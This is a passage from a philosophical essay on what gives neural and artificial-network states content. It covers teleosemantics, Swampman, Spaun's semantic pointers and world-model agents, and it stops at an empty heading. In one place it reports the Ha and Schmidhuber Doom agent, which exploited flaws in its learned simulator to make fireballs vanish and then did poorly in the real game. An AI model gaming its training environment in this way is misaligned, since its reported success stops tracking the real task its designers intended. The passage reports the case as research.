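2. Find what R had to correspond to on those occasions for the mechanism to supply food in the usual way. It had to correspond to food at that place and time.

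So R means roughly "frog food here now", and the frog is wrong about pellets. Millikan also has an answer to the problem of distal content, because retinal patches don't feed frogs. She doesn't need R to be very reliable. A beaver warns others of danger by slapping its tail on the water, and the splash can mean danger despite many false alarms, as long as diving for cover was useful often enough.

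One objection is that this method makes contents too specific. A fly with a disease, or a crow standing nearby, could make a snap fatal, so perhaps R means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that the visual system would then need to be sensitive to signals carrying information about infections and crows, and it gets no such signals. But if most flies are healthy, a small dark moving patch is fairly good evidence of uninfected food, so it isn't clear why it carries information about food and not about uninfected food.

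Paul Pietroski's objection to Millikan's theory concerns imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red things. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. As a result they avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that B means something like "no snorf here". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

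Millikan accepts this result. She thinks a state need not be caused by the property it represents. Otherwise, she argues, a tortoise could not represent something as food, since nobody can see nutritional value. This is a good point about food, but it is harder to believe about the kimu, because their behaviour shows no sensitivity to snorf.

On Karen Neander's theory, the kimu has representations of red. She holds that a perceptual state represents whatever the system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Selection can favour only sensitivities that ancestral animals had. Ancestral frogs' eyes were sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value or to whether something belonged to the biological order of flies. So R means "small dark moving thing". She rules out the retinal patch as the content because selection favoured responses to the patch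 as a means of responding to the object.

Manolo Martínez proposes instead that R represents the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and nutritional value so often go together. That makes the content something like "fly". If we assume that bees nourish the frog, the theories mark its 1,000 snaps as follows:

| Account | Content of R | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | Fly, bee or pellet | 1,000 | 0 |
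| Neander | Small dark moving thing | 1,000 | 0 |
| Millikan | Frog food | 980 | 20 |
| Martínez | Fly | 900 | 100 |

Neander's theory gives the same marks as the simple causal theory, but it allows for error. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander can say that this frog misrepresents the hand, whereas on the simple theory hands would become part of the content.

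The disagreement matters because the content of R determines which snaps are mistakes, and so what a scientist has to explain. If R means "food", a healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has made an error. If R means "small dark moving thing", the frog's visual system has worked perfectly, and the frog is just unlucky that the pellet isn't edible. Neander argues that the content she proposes fits the science of vision, since theories of vision usually hold that the brain represents an object's visible surface before anything deeper. Millikan's content seems more useful for explaining why frogs have the reflex.

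If we say that each content is right for its own purpose, the content depends on the purpose of whoever describes the frog, so it is no longer independent of interpreters. Fodor pressed this objection against teleosemantics, and according to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that nobody has answered it convincingly. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in leaving the content somewhat indeterminate, and Karl Bergman compares the indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness. It is at least much narrower than the indeterminacy in Searle's example of symbols that could equally concern chess or the stock market, since none of these theories allows R to be about chess.

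Neander's theory is also less ambitious than the others. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* notes that she restricts it to low-level cognition that doesn't involve concepts. Some restriction is necessary because people can think about tomorrow, even though tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about it. If feature 602 works like a concept, her account of the frog would have to be extended to explain what the feature represents.

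### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to discuss philosophy. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the etiological theory his organs have no functions. Standard teleosemantics therefore implies that his brain states have no content.

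The same would apply to an accidental duplicate of the frog. When a fly went past, the duplicate would go into a state just like R, shoot out its tongue and swallow the fly. But the state wouldn't be about flies, food or anything else, and a snap at a pellet wouldn't be a mistake.

Many people find this very hard to believe. Even Davidson's closest friends couldn't tell that anything had changed, and they would find Swampman's remarks as witty and meaningful as Davidson's. The argument is stronger if it includes consciousness. Many philosophers think that what someone experiences at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red. Presumably it then seems to him that something is red, and that is already an intentional state.

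The philosopher Rosa Cao adds that history-based accounts fit poorly with scientific practice. Lettvin and colleagues, for instance, worked out what the convexity detectors respond to by moving objects in front of living frogs, without studying the frogs' ancestry. They would have got the same recordings from a swamp frog. But when they said that these fibres detect *bugs*, they assumed that the function of frogs' vision is to find food and avoid predators, and a teleosemanticist would say that vision has this function because of the frogs' history.

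Millikan replies that the intuition about Swampman is false. In 1700, before anyone knew that water is H₂O, people might naturally have thought that there could be water without any H₂O in it, and they would have been wrong. Likewise, she thinks that representation has a hidden nature, which is historical. So in her view Swampman could exist but couldn't have thoughts. Biology already has some historical kinds. For example, nothing can be your offspring unless it descends from you, however closely it resembles you.

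This reply shows only that the intuition could be wrong. Chemists had strong independent evidence that water is H₂O, and Millikan needs similar evidence that an animal's history explains something about representation that its present organisation can't. Her best candidate is the match between R and food. In an ordinary frog, ancestral success explains why R tends to occur when food is around, whereas in the swamp frog the match is an accident.

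David Papineau, who developed his version of teleosemantics at about the same time as Millikan, accepts that the intuition may be true but denies that it matters. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what representation is in the actual world, where no Swampman exists. Someone can discover that all actual thoughts get their content from selection without claiming that they do in every possible world. Peter Schulte objects that this gives up too much. Teleosemanticists wanted to explain what having thoughts consists in, and if a merely possible creature could have thoughts without any selection, then having thoughts can't simply consist in having states with a certain selection history.

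*What Really Lives in the Swamp* argues that we should treat Swampman as an illustration, not a counterexample. Other philosophers keep the link between content and function but don't make function depend on history. Bence Nanay holds roughly that a trait has a function if performing that function *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. The swamp frog's detector then has a function as soon as it exists, because detecting food would help the frog survive. Critics have attacked this account heavily, but it shows that one can deny that Swampman lacks content without giving up on function.

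### Functions from learning

Evolution is not the only process that preserves things because of what they do. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics requires three things of a system that represents:

- It produces some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
- Some process has stabilised this outcome. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to the system's survival.
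- The system achieves the outcome by means of internal states that bear useful relations to the world, such as carrying information about it.

The frog meets all three conditions, because it catches insects from different positions and in different light, and natural selection has favoured frogs that do so.

Shea agrees that Swampman's states have no settled content when he first appears. But as Landau and Keren explain, Shea thinks they can acquire content as Swampman interacts with the world and learns from his successes and failures. The swamp frog might not need to learn. If its snaps have kept it fed and alive for a month, then catching food has contributed to its survival, and this can give the snap a function.

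The same reasoning applies to artificial networks. A state in a network can persist through training because it helped the network succeed. Landau and Keren conclude that lacking an evolutionary history need not prevent a language model from having representations. Shea also allows functions that come from a designer's intentions, but any content based on these functions would be derived.

Some critics think Shea's conditions are too easy to satisfy. A plant that closes its flowers in response to either temperature or light produces an outcome robustly, to a minimal degree. William Ramsey makes a related objection to theories that credit simple detectors with content. The sensor in an automatic tap detects hands and turns on the water, but we seem to have no need to say that it represents hands. Morgan and Piccinini reply that neuroscientists often call single detectors representations because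 they belong to a larger system that works as a map or model. That may be true of the frog, since its convexity detectors end in an orderly map of the retina. But a state that only triggers a snap may be no more of a representation than the sensor in the tap.

Even where learning does give a state a function, it may not be clear which function. Suppose engineers build a robot frog whose controller is a neural network. They give it one point for each insect it catches and take away one point for each pellet. Detector A responds to all small dark moving things, while detector B responds to flies and bees but ignores pellets. If the training includes 900 flies, 80 bees and no pellets, both detectors score 980, so the feedback gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If we add 20 pellets, the scores are

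$$A: 980 - 20 = 960, \qquad B: 980.$$

Now training can favour B, and it does so because B distinguishes insects from pellets.

So learning gives a state the content X and not Y only if the state persisted because its correlation with X improved the system's performance; the correlation alone isn't enough. X and Y must also have sometimes occurred separately during training, or at least have had different effects on success. Otherwise, learning has selected for "X or Y", or for some feature that X and Y share. No finite training will exclude every rival content. Detector B may rely on wings, in which case "small dark winged thing" fits its record as well as "insect" does. A follower of Neander will then say that B represents the wings, while a follower of Millikan will say that it represents whatever earned the points.

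Fodor raised a further worry about learning. Suppose a teacher trains a student to produce a certain mental state in response to dogs, and the student sees a fox just after the training ends. If the fox triggers the state, we want to call this a mistake. But the same fox would have triggered the state just before the training ended, so perhaps the student really learned "dog or fox". We can answer that the teacher would have corrected the student, but the teacher would have done so only because they *meant* the state to be for dogs. The student's standard would then be borrowed from the teacher, as it might be for Harnad's horse detector.

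This is a serious worry, but it doesn't apply equally to all learning. A young frog that learns to ignore pellets because they don't nourish it has no teacher. Even when there is a teacher, the teacher's intentions may explain only why the feedback exists, not what the state is about. A breeder can select sheepdogs for their ability to notice strays, but it doesn't follow that a sheepdog's perception of a stray gets its content from the breeder.

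What an artificial network's states represent, then, depends a lot on what the feedback responds to. The robot frog gains points for catching insects, so its success depends on the insects. If engineers instead reward a network for matching the labels people have given to pictures, its success depends on the labels. If those people regularly label foxes as dogs, training will favour a state that responds to both, and the network will have learned what people call "dogs" without learning to tell dogs from foxes.

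## Spaun, a brain model whose concepts can regenerate images

The frog's detector triggers a snap and, as far as anyone knows, does little else. Someone who has the concept of a fly can also remember flies, count them, and infer that a fly with one wing can't get far. The argument for content in neural networks began with states that can be used in this more flexible way, so a fair test of the argument needs a network that has such states. One candidate is Spaun, a simulated brain built by a team under Chris Eliasmith, a philosopher and neuroscientist at the University of Waterloo.

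In *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*, Eliasmith (2012) contrasts Spaun with simulations of a billion neurons or more, which nobody had connected to a range of specific behaviours. Spaun has only 2.5 million neurons, but it performs eight tasks. Its input is a series of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters. Its only output is the movement of a simulated arm, which draws the answers. An "A" followed by a number specifies the next task, and Spaun can do the tasks in any order without changes to the model.

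| Task | What Spaun has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Redraw a digit in the same handwriting | The copies keep features of the original's style |
| Recognition | Draw its own standard version of a handwritten digit | 94% correct; people score about 98% |
| Reward | Find which of three options pays best as the odds change | It adapts its choices |
| List memory | Redraw a list of digits in order | 17 of 22 human averages fall within the model's 95% confidence intervals |
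| Counting | Start at one digit and count on by another | It reproduces human reaction times |
| Questions | Give the digit at a certain position, or the position of a certain digit | It yields a new prediction about human behaviour |
| Finding a rule | Given 0 0 7 4 → 7 4 and 0 0 2 4 → 2 4, complete 0 0 1 4 | The first neural model to solve the task |
| Reasoning | Complete 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? | An adjusted 88%; people average 89% on comparable problems |

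The team ran 40 versions of Spaun, each with randomly chosen neuron properties, to compare them with a group of people on the memory task. The models' recall, like people's, was better for the beginning and end of a list than for the middle.

Spaun can't learn a completely new task or move its eyes, and its perceptions and concepts hardly extend beyond the digits from 0 to 9. *Spaun 2.0* (Choo, 2018) describes a later version that has about 6.6 million neurons and performs 12 tasks. This version can process colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, follow general instructions, and adapt when unfamiliar forces act on its arm.

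### From an image to a vector and back

Eliasmith explains in a draft book chapter, *Biological cognition*, how a network can compress an image of 28 by 28 pixels from 784 numbers to 50. The image passes through layers of 1,000, 500 and 300 units to a top layer of 50, and each layer learns to summarise the statistics of the one below. Eliasmith calls the resulting vector a semantic pointer.

The "pointer" in "semantic pointer" comes from computer science, where it means the address of some data in memory. Programs can pass the short address around and fetch the data only when they need it. An ordinary address has an arbitrary relation to the data, as the word "horse" has to horses. A semantic pointer is a compressed version of what it points to, so similar images tend to produce similar pointers. A system can therefore sort images by comparing their pointers, without recovering the images.

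The network can also run in reverse. Hunsberger (2015), in *How to Train Spaun's Visual System*, gives the equations for a single pair of layers. Let the $v$'s be the activities of the lower layer and the $h$'s those of the upper layer. Encoding an image and generating one then use the same weights in opposite directions:

$$h_j = f\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}v_i + c_j\Big), \qquad v_i = f\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}h_j + b_i\Big)$$

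Here $c_j$ and $b_i$ are constants, and $f$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To regenerate an image, one fixes the 50 numbers at the top and computes the layers below, down to the pixels. If the original was a slanted 8, the result is also a slanted 8.

To get a typical 8 instead, one averages the pointers for many 8s and runs the network top-down from the average. Small random changes to the average produce a variety of plausible 8s. The typical 2 looks slightly odd because it blends 2s with a flat base and 2s with a loop. No one writes a 2 like that, so the typical image isn't a stored copy of any example.

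Spaun has two kinds of vector that might be called its concept of a 2, and the 50 numbers are only one of them. Nengo's *Introduction to the Semantic Pointer Architecture* explains that Spaun first compresses the image into a visual pointer, then maps this onto a separate conceptual pointer. The visual pointer preserves the slant of a particular 2, and Spaun needs it for copying. The conceptual pointer, which the team labels TWO, is the same for all the 2s that Spaun recognises, and Spaun uses it to remember, count and reason.

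In Spaun, the vector that works most like a concept can regenerate an image only through a link back to a different vector, a visual pointer such as the average for each digit. Eliasmith allows for this because he thinks any concept is connected with too much information for the brain to have it all active at once, so a pointer carries only part of the content and gives access to the rest.

He supports this with experiments on people. In a brain-imaging study by Simmons and colleagues, people who listed the first words that came to mind for a target word mainly used language areas. When they imagined a situation involving the thing the word named, areas for mental imagery and memory became active. Similarly, the visual network can sort images by their pointers alone but needs its lower layers to recover what an image looked like.

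### Binding vectors together

Remembering the list "4 3 2" takes more than having vectors for 4, 3 and 2 active, since the same three vectors would be active for "2 3 4". Spaun solves this by binding each digit to a vector for its position and adding up the results. The binding operation is circular convolution. For vectors with $n$ numbers each, which we count from 0 to $n-1$, it is

$$(a \circledast b)_k = \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j)\bmod n}$$

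The "mod $n$" means the count wraps around, so position $-1$ is the last position. The result has as many numbers as $a$ or $b$.

Another chapter of *Biological cognition*, on syntax, applies this operation to the sentence "The dog chases the boy". Suppose that the vector for dogs is $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the vector for the role of agent, the one who does the chasing, is $(0.9, 0.4, -0.2)$. Binding them gives

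$$\begin{aligned}
c_0 &= 0.6(0.9) + 0.8(-0.2) + 0(0.4) = 0.38\\
c_1 &= 0.6(0.4) + 0.8(0.9) + 0(-0.2) = 0.96\\
c_2 &= 0.6(-0.2) + 0.8(0.4) + 0(0.9) = 0.20
\end{aligned}$$

To find who is chasing, we bind $c$ to an approximate inverse of the agent vector. We get this inverse by keeping the first number and reversing the order of the others, which gives $(0.9, -0.2, 0.4)$. The result of the binding is about $(0.69, 0.87, 0.14)$.

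This answer is close to the dog vector but not identical to it, so the system needs a clean-up memory, which compares the answer with every stored vector. A standard measure of similarity is the dot product, which we calculate by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. The dot product of the answer and the dog vector is 1.11. If the vector for boys is $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$, its dot product with the answer is only 0.03, so the clean-up memory returns the dog vector.

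The whole sentence is a sum of three bindings:

$$P = \text{verb}\circledast\text{chase} + \text{agent}\circledast\text{dog} + \text{theme}\circledast\text{boy}$$

Linguists call whoever gets chased the "theme". Each added binding makes the others noisier to recover, and with only three dimensions the noise would soon make them unrecognisable. Eliasmith estimates that an adult vocabulary with complex sentences needs about 2,400 dimensions. Binding two vectors of that size would take about 240,000 neurons, which would fit in less than 1.5 square millimetres of human cortex.

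A network can also transform a sentence without first separating it into its parts. Binding $P$ to a suitable vector turns "The dog chases the boy" into "The boy hugs the dog", plus some noise. The network can learn such a transformation from examples by estimating the vector that turns each input into its output and averaging the estimates. Spaun uses a similar method in the reasoning task. Given 1, 11, 111; 2, 22, 222; and 3, 33, it extracts the relation between neighbouring items and draws 333.

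### Are the vectors concepts?

In his doctoral dissertation, *How Neurons Mean*, Eliasmith (2000) considers four criteria that Jerry Fodor proposed for concepts: they cause other mental states, they sort things into categories, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Eliasmith argues that a tiny network can meet all four. Its input is any number from 1 to 10, its middle layer computes how far the number is from 2, and its last layer responds if the number lies between 1.80 and 2.20. Changing the weights would change the category, and a second network with a lower limit of 1.81 would share the category well enough.

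But a cell that detects visual edges would meet these criteria too, and Eliasmith concedes that this probably isn't what people mean by a concept. He omits another of Fodor's criteria, that the content of a complex thought must come from the contents of its parts, partly because nobody had shown that animals' concepts combine in this way. That is a fair reason not to require it of all concepts, but the criterion does separate an edge detector from the kind of state that interests us here.

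TWO is much more like a concept than an edge detector is. Spaun arrives at TWO from many different handwritten shapes, and so uses it to sort them into a category. Spaun also uses TWO in inferences. The same vector helps produce 5 when Spaun counts on 3 from 2, and helps complete a series of digits that Spaun hasn't encountered before. The team designed the components to work across tasks, so the states for 2 in memory and in counting are related.

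In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a stricter test, the Generality Constraint. If someone can think that *a* is F, and can also think about *b* and about being G, they must be able to think that *b* is F and that *a* is G. For example, anyone who can think that Ava is happy and that Ben is tired can also think that Ben is happy. Someone who could think about happiness only in connection with Ava wouldn't have the concept of happiness.

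Spaun meets a small-scale version of this constraint. If it can store a 2 in third place and a 7 in first place, it can also store a 7 in third place and a 2 in first place, because binding works for any digit and any position. But Evans was concerned with thoughts that something is the case, and Spaun can ascribe few properties to a digit beyond its place in a list or series. It can't think that 2 is even or that 7 is unlucky. If the constraint applies only to concepts a thinker already has, Spaun doesn't violate it by lacking these concepts, but having so few makes the constraint easy to meet.

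The wider architecture does more than Spaun. Eliasmith describes a network of 10,000 neurons that received vectors for the sentence "The dog chasing the boy caused the boy to fall" and the question "Who fell?". Its output was closest to the vector for boys. However, the researchers had translated both the sentence and the question into vectors, and Eliasmith says that how a brain would do this is far from settled.

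In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made systematic recombination central to their case against neural networks as models of thought. People who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network's architecture has to explain why these two abilities go together, not just allow for both. Otherwise, it would be a coincidence that we never meet anyone who has only one of them. They proposed that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that a thinker who has the parts and the rules for combining them can build either thought.

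Circular convolution offers an explanation of this kind, since a system that can bind John to the agent role and Mary to the theme role can use the same operation to swap them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the bound vector $(0.38, 0.96, 0.20)$ doesn't contain $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ as a part, in the way that a written sentence about a dog contains the word "dog". Eliasmith accepts that his architecture isn't perfectly compositional. Each binding loses information, so sentences that are nested too deeply can't be decoded. He regards this as an advantage, because people also lose track of such sentences.

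I think Eliasmith has the stronger argument, because the system can recover the dog vector when a task requires it, and the recovered vector affects what happens next. I see little reason why the vector would also have to be physically present inside the compound.

Passing these tests still doesn't give the vectors content. As with Searle's chess example, the calculations would be the same whatever the vectors stood for. In the team's videos of Spaun, thought bubbles above the brain areas display words such as "TWO". The researchers get these words by comparing the neural activity with a list of known vectors. Spaun doesn't use this decoding, so if the vector for TWO is about anything, something other than the label must make it so.

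### Eliasmith's theory of content

Eliasmith's answer starts from how well one can reconstruct a stimulus from the neural activity it causes. Crickets have tiny hairs that respond to wind. Researchers moved one hair and recorded the spikes, or electrical pulses, of the neuron attached to it. They replaced each spike with a fixed curve and added up the curves. The sum closely matched the hair's movement, so the spikes carried information about the movement to the rest of the cricket's nervous system. Eliasmith calls such a rule for reconstruction a decoder, and he thinks decoders determine which properties a state represents a thing as having.

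He also thinks a state's meaning depends partly on how the animal uses it. If a state occurred whenever something blue was in view, but the animal never used it to pick out blue things, it would be odd to say the state meant "blue" to the animal.

A further rule determines which thing the state ascribes the properties to. *Neurosemantics and Categories* (Eliasmith, 2005) proposes that a state refers to the causes on which it has the highest statistical dependence across all stimulus conditions, including changes in distance, lighting and speed. A cause must exchange energy with the state, which excludes coincidences. If two people are looking at the same cat, their brain states may match each other better than either matches the cat, but neither state refers to the other because no energy passes between the two brains in the relevant way.

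He measures dependence by mutual information. If $X$ is a possible referent and $V$ is the state, then

$$I(X;V) = \sum_{x,v} p(x,v)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,v)}{p(x)\,p(v)}$$

The result is in bits. It is 0 if $X$ and $V$ are independent, and 1 if each has two equally likely values and they always match.

Suppose that a dog is present half the time, and that a state is right about this 90 per cent of the time, with both kinds of error equally common. The state is then active with a dog present 45 per cent of the time and inactive with no dog present 45 per cent of the time, and each kind of error accounts for 5 per cent. So

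$$I(\text{dog};V) = 0.9\log_2\frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

Now take the pattern of activity in the retina that dogs usually produce. Suppose that it also occurs half the time, and that the state matches it 98 per cent of the time:

$$I(\text{retina};V) = 0.98\log_2\frac{0.49}{0.25} + 0.02\log_2\frac{0.01}{0.25} \approx 0.86 \text{ bits}.$$

The state therefore refers to the pattern of activity in the retina and not to dogs. This is again the problem of distal content, also called the distality problem.

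These figures also depend on how common dogs are. If a dog is present only 1 per cent of the time and the state is still right 90 per cent of the time in either case, the mutual information falls to about 0.02 bits. The calculation therefore requires the frequency of each condition, which "all stimulus conditions" doesn't specify. The laboratory frog that met mostly pellets raised a similar problem for the idea that a state represents its most common cause.

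### Does the restriction exclude the nearer cause?

Eliasmith saw that the rule would make brain states refer to nearby brain activity. He therefore excludes any cause that the computational description of the nervous system covers, if that description explains the dependence between the cause and the state. This rules out retinal activity as a referent, because it is part of the brain's own processing.

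The restriction works fairly well for some states. One group of neurons tracks the eye's horizontal position, and its activity depends closely on commands from other neurons. Once we exclude those other neurons as referents, the eye's position is a plausible referent, because little apart from the eye muscles lies between the group and the eye.

Much else lies between a brain and a dog, including the light that enters the eye. The restriction doesn't exclude this light, because it isn't neural activity. If the state matches a certain pattern of light 97 per cent of the time, its mutual information with the light is about 0.81 bits, which is still more than the 0.53 bits for the dog.

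Other numbers wouldn't help the dog. If dogs affect the state only by way of the light, a theorem of information theory called the data-processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(\text{light};V) \geq I(\text{dog};V).$$

At best, then, the dog can tie with the light.

Eliasmith anticipated an objection about light in his dissertation and gave several replies. One is that the state doesn't depend on any particular photon, since the neurons keep firing after the retina has absorbed it. This is true, but the rival candidate for what the state represents is a type of light pattern, which many different photons can produce.

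Eliasmith also notes that dogs are noisy, furry and smelly, so light explains only part of the state's dependence on them. But if dogs affect the state only through light, sound, smell and touch, the inequality applies to all of these combined. He replies that the dog is the source of them all and is a much simpler referent than the combination. This is a sensible reason for preferring the dog, but it relies on simplicity and a common source, not on statistical dependence alone.

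His most promising reply is that the system later ascribes properties that make sense for dogs but not for light, such as being vicious. His theory allows this appeal to the state's use. But the reply presupposes that some other state already means "vicious". If that state also gets its referent by statistical dependence, we can ask why it isn't about a pattern of light and sound that vicious animals produce.

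The same difficulty affects his account of error. He says that a state misrepresents a cat as a dog if it depends most on dogs across all conditions but most on the cat in the present one. That account works only if the state already refers to dogs.

For Spaun, the nearest external cause is an array of pixels. If someone means to write a 7 but makes it look like a 1, Spaun's activity will correlate more closely with the pixels than with the writer's intention. The number two can't be the cause, because numbers don't exchange energy with anything. Yet when Spaun counts up 3 from 2 and gets 5, its answer is correct because of a fact about numbers, not shapes. Eliasmith has a similar problem with thoughts about unicorns. He says they refer to depictions of unicorns, but someone who thinks there are no unicorns isn't denying that there are pictures of them.

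### Ryder's sources of correlation

Dan Ryder's dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), has a better explanation of why a state might be about dogs. Ryder argues that evolution designed the cerebral cortex to build models of the environment. He relies on a theory called SINBAD, according to which cortical cells come to interact in ways that match regularities in the world. These regularities centre on what he calls sources of correlation. A cell's function is to correspond to the particular source that tuned it.

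A dog is a source of correlation because it explains why a certain shape, a bark, a smell and the feel of fur so often occur together. A pattern of light doesn't explain this, even if the cell's activity depends more closely on the light. Ryder can therefore take the dog as the content without requiring it to have the highest mutual information with the cell's activity. Eliasmith also remarks that the dog is the source of the light, the sound and the smell, but on Ryder's account being the source determines the content.

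As in other versions of teleosemantics, the function allows for error, so a cell tuned by dogs misrepresents a fox that triggers it. The account is closest to Martínez's proposal about the frog.

Ryder's account leaves some content unsettled. If Ava has met only labradors, the source that tuned her cell could be labradors, dogs or one particular family of dogs. Content on this account also depends on history, so a newly formed Swampman's cells would correspond to nothing.

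The source of correlation among Spaun's pixels is presumably the way people write numerals, which would make TWO about written 2s. But Spaun's cells lack the history that Ryder requires. The designers calculated most of the connection weights, and in the finished model only the reward task changes them. If TWO has a function, that function may come from the designers' intentions, in which case TWO's content is derived.

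### Pulvermüller's word circuits

The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller has a related complaint about theories that separate concepts from perception and action. In *Neurobiological Mechanisms for Semantic Feature Extraction and Conceptual Flexibility* (2018), he quotes a defender of such theories who suggests grounding a concept by drawing a line from it to the corresponding sensory information. Pulvermüller replies that this leaves out how the system selects the right concept for what it perceives. The link from Spaun's visual pointers to its conceptual pointers looks like such a line. Eliasmith notes that a biologically plausible learning rule could have set the weights, but his team used more efficient methods.

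Pulvermüller and his colleagues built models that reproduce important features of the cortex's structure and connections. They had the models imitate learning words in the presence of the objects and actions that the words refer to. Through this learning, the models formed strongly connected circuits that linked a word's form to information about its referent. These circuits spread across many areas, including visual and motor areas.

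The models predict that action words will involve neurons in the motor system and that words for visible things will involve the visual system. Pulvermüller cites many experiments that support this. Such activity may not be necessary for the concept, given the evidence from patients with motor impairments, but it suggests how a word could become connected to perception and action without a programmer assigning the connections.

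These circuits meet the information condition, and also the use condition if they guide what the system does. What they refer to is less clear. A child may often hear "dog" while a dog, a lead and its owner are all in view, and the circuit could come to include features of all three. Pulvermüller says that the learned sets of features may or may not correspond to anything real, so he doesn't treat the circuit as a perfect copy of its referent. Ryder's idea could help, because the dog explains why the bark and the fur go together, and the lead doesn't. But then the circuit would be about dogs partly because dogs caused its features to occur together, and not only because it links the word to perception and action.

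## An agent that practises in its own simulated world

Spaun can regenerate a typical 2, but a still image doesn't show how a thing behaves when acted on. Some artificial agents (programs that play a game or control a robot) learn to predict that behaviour too. The network that makes the predictions is called a world model, and the agent can practise inside it instead of in the real game or on the real robot. If any existing systems simulate the things their states might be about, these agents do.

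### Dodging fireballs that aren't there

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, set the pattern for much of this work by combining ideas that Schmidhuber had been publishing since 1990. Their agent has three parts. In a car-racing game, they work as follows:

- A vision network with about 4.3 million weights compresses each frame of the game into a vector $z$ of 32 numbers.
- A memory network with about 420,000 weights predicts the next $z$ from the current one, the agent's action $a$, and a running summary $h$ of what has happened so far.
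- A controller with only 867 weights picks the next action from $z$ and $h$.

The memory network's output is a probability for each possible next vector:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

The training has four steps:

1. The agent acts at random in 10,000 runs of the game, and the researchers record the frames and actions.
2. The vision network learns to compress the frames so that it can rebuild them.
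3. The memory network learns to predict the next compressed frame.
4. An evolutionary algorithm tries out many versions of the controller, and breeds new versions from those that score best.

With both $z$ and $h$, the controller averaged 906 points, which counts as solving the game. A controller given only $z$ averaged 632 and wobbled on sharp corners. So $h$, the memory network's state, carries information about what will happen next, and the controller relies on that information.

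In that experiment the controller still practised in the real game. The next one used the shooting game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the agent. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. This time the memory network also predicted whether the agent would die, so it could replace the game completely. The controller trained only in this replacement, and then the researchers tested it in the real game. They also varied a setting called temperature, which controls how random the simulation is. A later version of the work, Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), gives the average scores:

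| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulation but did no better in the real game than an agent that acts at random, which scores 210. Ha and Schmidhuber had noticed in early experiments that the agent could move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, or made a fireball vanish as it formed. More randomness in the simulation made these tricks less reliable.

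The memory network has its weights because they helped to predict recordings of the real game, so according to teleosemantics, it misrepresents the game when it makes a fireball vanish. But the controller, whose only link to the real game is through the memory network, has its weights because they worked in the simulation. By the same standard, it isn't making a mistake when it makes simulated fireballs vanish.

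### Minecraft and real robots

Later agents practise in much more detailed simulations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. It could play the real game while it learned. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without playing the game itself. Dreamer 4 first learned to imitate the players, then improved by practising in its world model. In 1,000 tests of an hour each in the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent and found diamonds in 0.7 per cent. An agent that started from the general-purpose model Gemma 3 and only imitated the recordings made the pickaxe in 11 per cent.

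Hafner and colleagues also had a person play inside the simulation. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. But the simulation stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change.

Another of their experiments bears on whether the model has anything like concepts. Minecraft has three realms that look very different. The researchers trained a model on videos of all three, but included the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only one. The model could still predict much of what actions would do in the other two. On two measures of how well its images matched the real ones, it achieved 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement that came from having all the actions. So the model can combine what it learned about actions in one realm with scenes from realms where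 it was given none. This is a modest version of the recombination that Evans's Generality Constraint requires.

Robots can benefit from the same kind of practice. In *WEVO* (2026), the controller of a robot that handles objects while moving its whole body practised 480 times in a learned simulation, without further use of the hardware. Success rates in the simulation and on the real robot rose together, and the best training method averaged 75 per cent success on three real tasks.

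### Two things called simulation

Searle's remark that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet was about a computer that simulates a thinker, whereas Dreamer 4 simulates the things a thinker might think about. Simulated fireballs don't burn, so the agent can practise with them safely. Spaun involves both kinds of simulation, because a computer simulates the neurons of a brain and those neurons reproduce what the digit 2 looks like.

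When Ava imagines a storm, nothing in her head gets wet, but she is still thinking about a storm. So the fact that a simulated storm gets nothing wet isn't evidence against content in a world model. Simulating a storm does not, however, put the model in contact with one.

Searle's point that the same symbols could be about chess or the stock market applies much better to a world model. The numbers in the model change the way a storm changes, which narrows what they could be about, but we can still ask what makes them about storms rather than something else that changes in the same way.

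### Why simulation might matter to content

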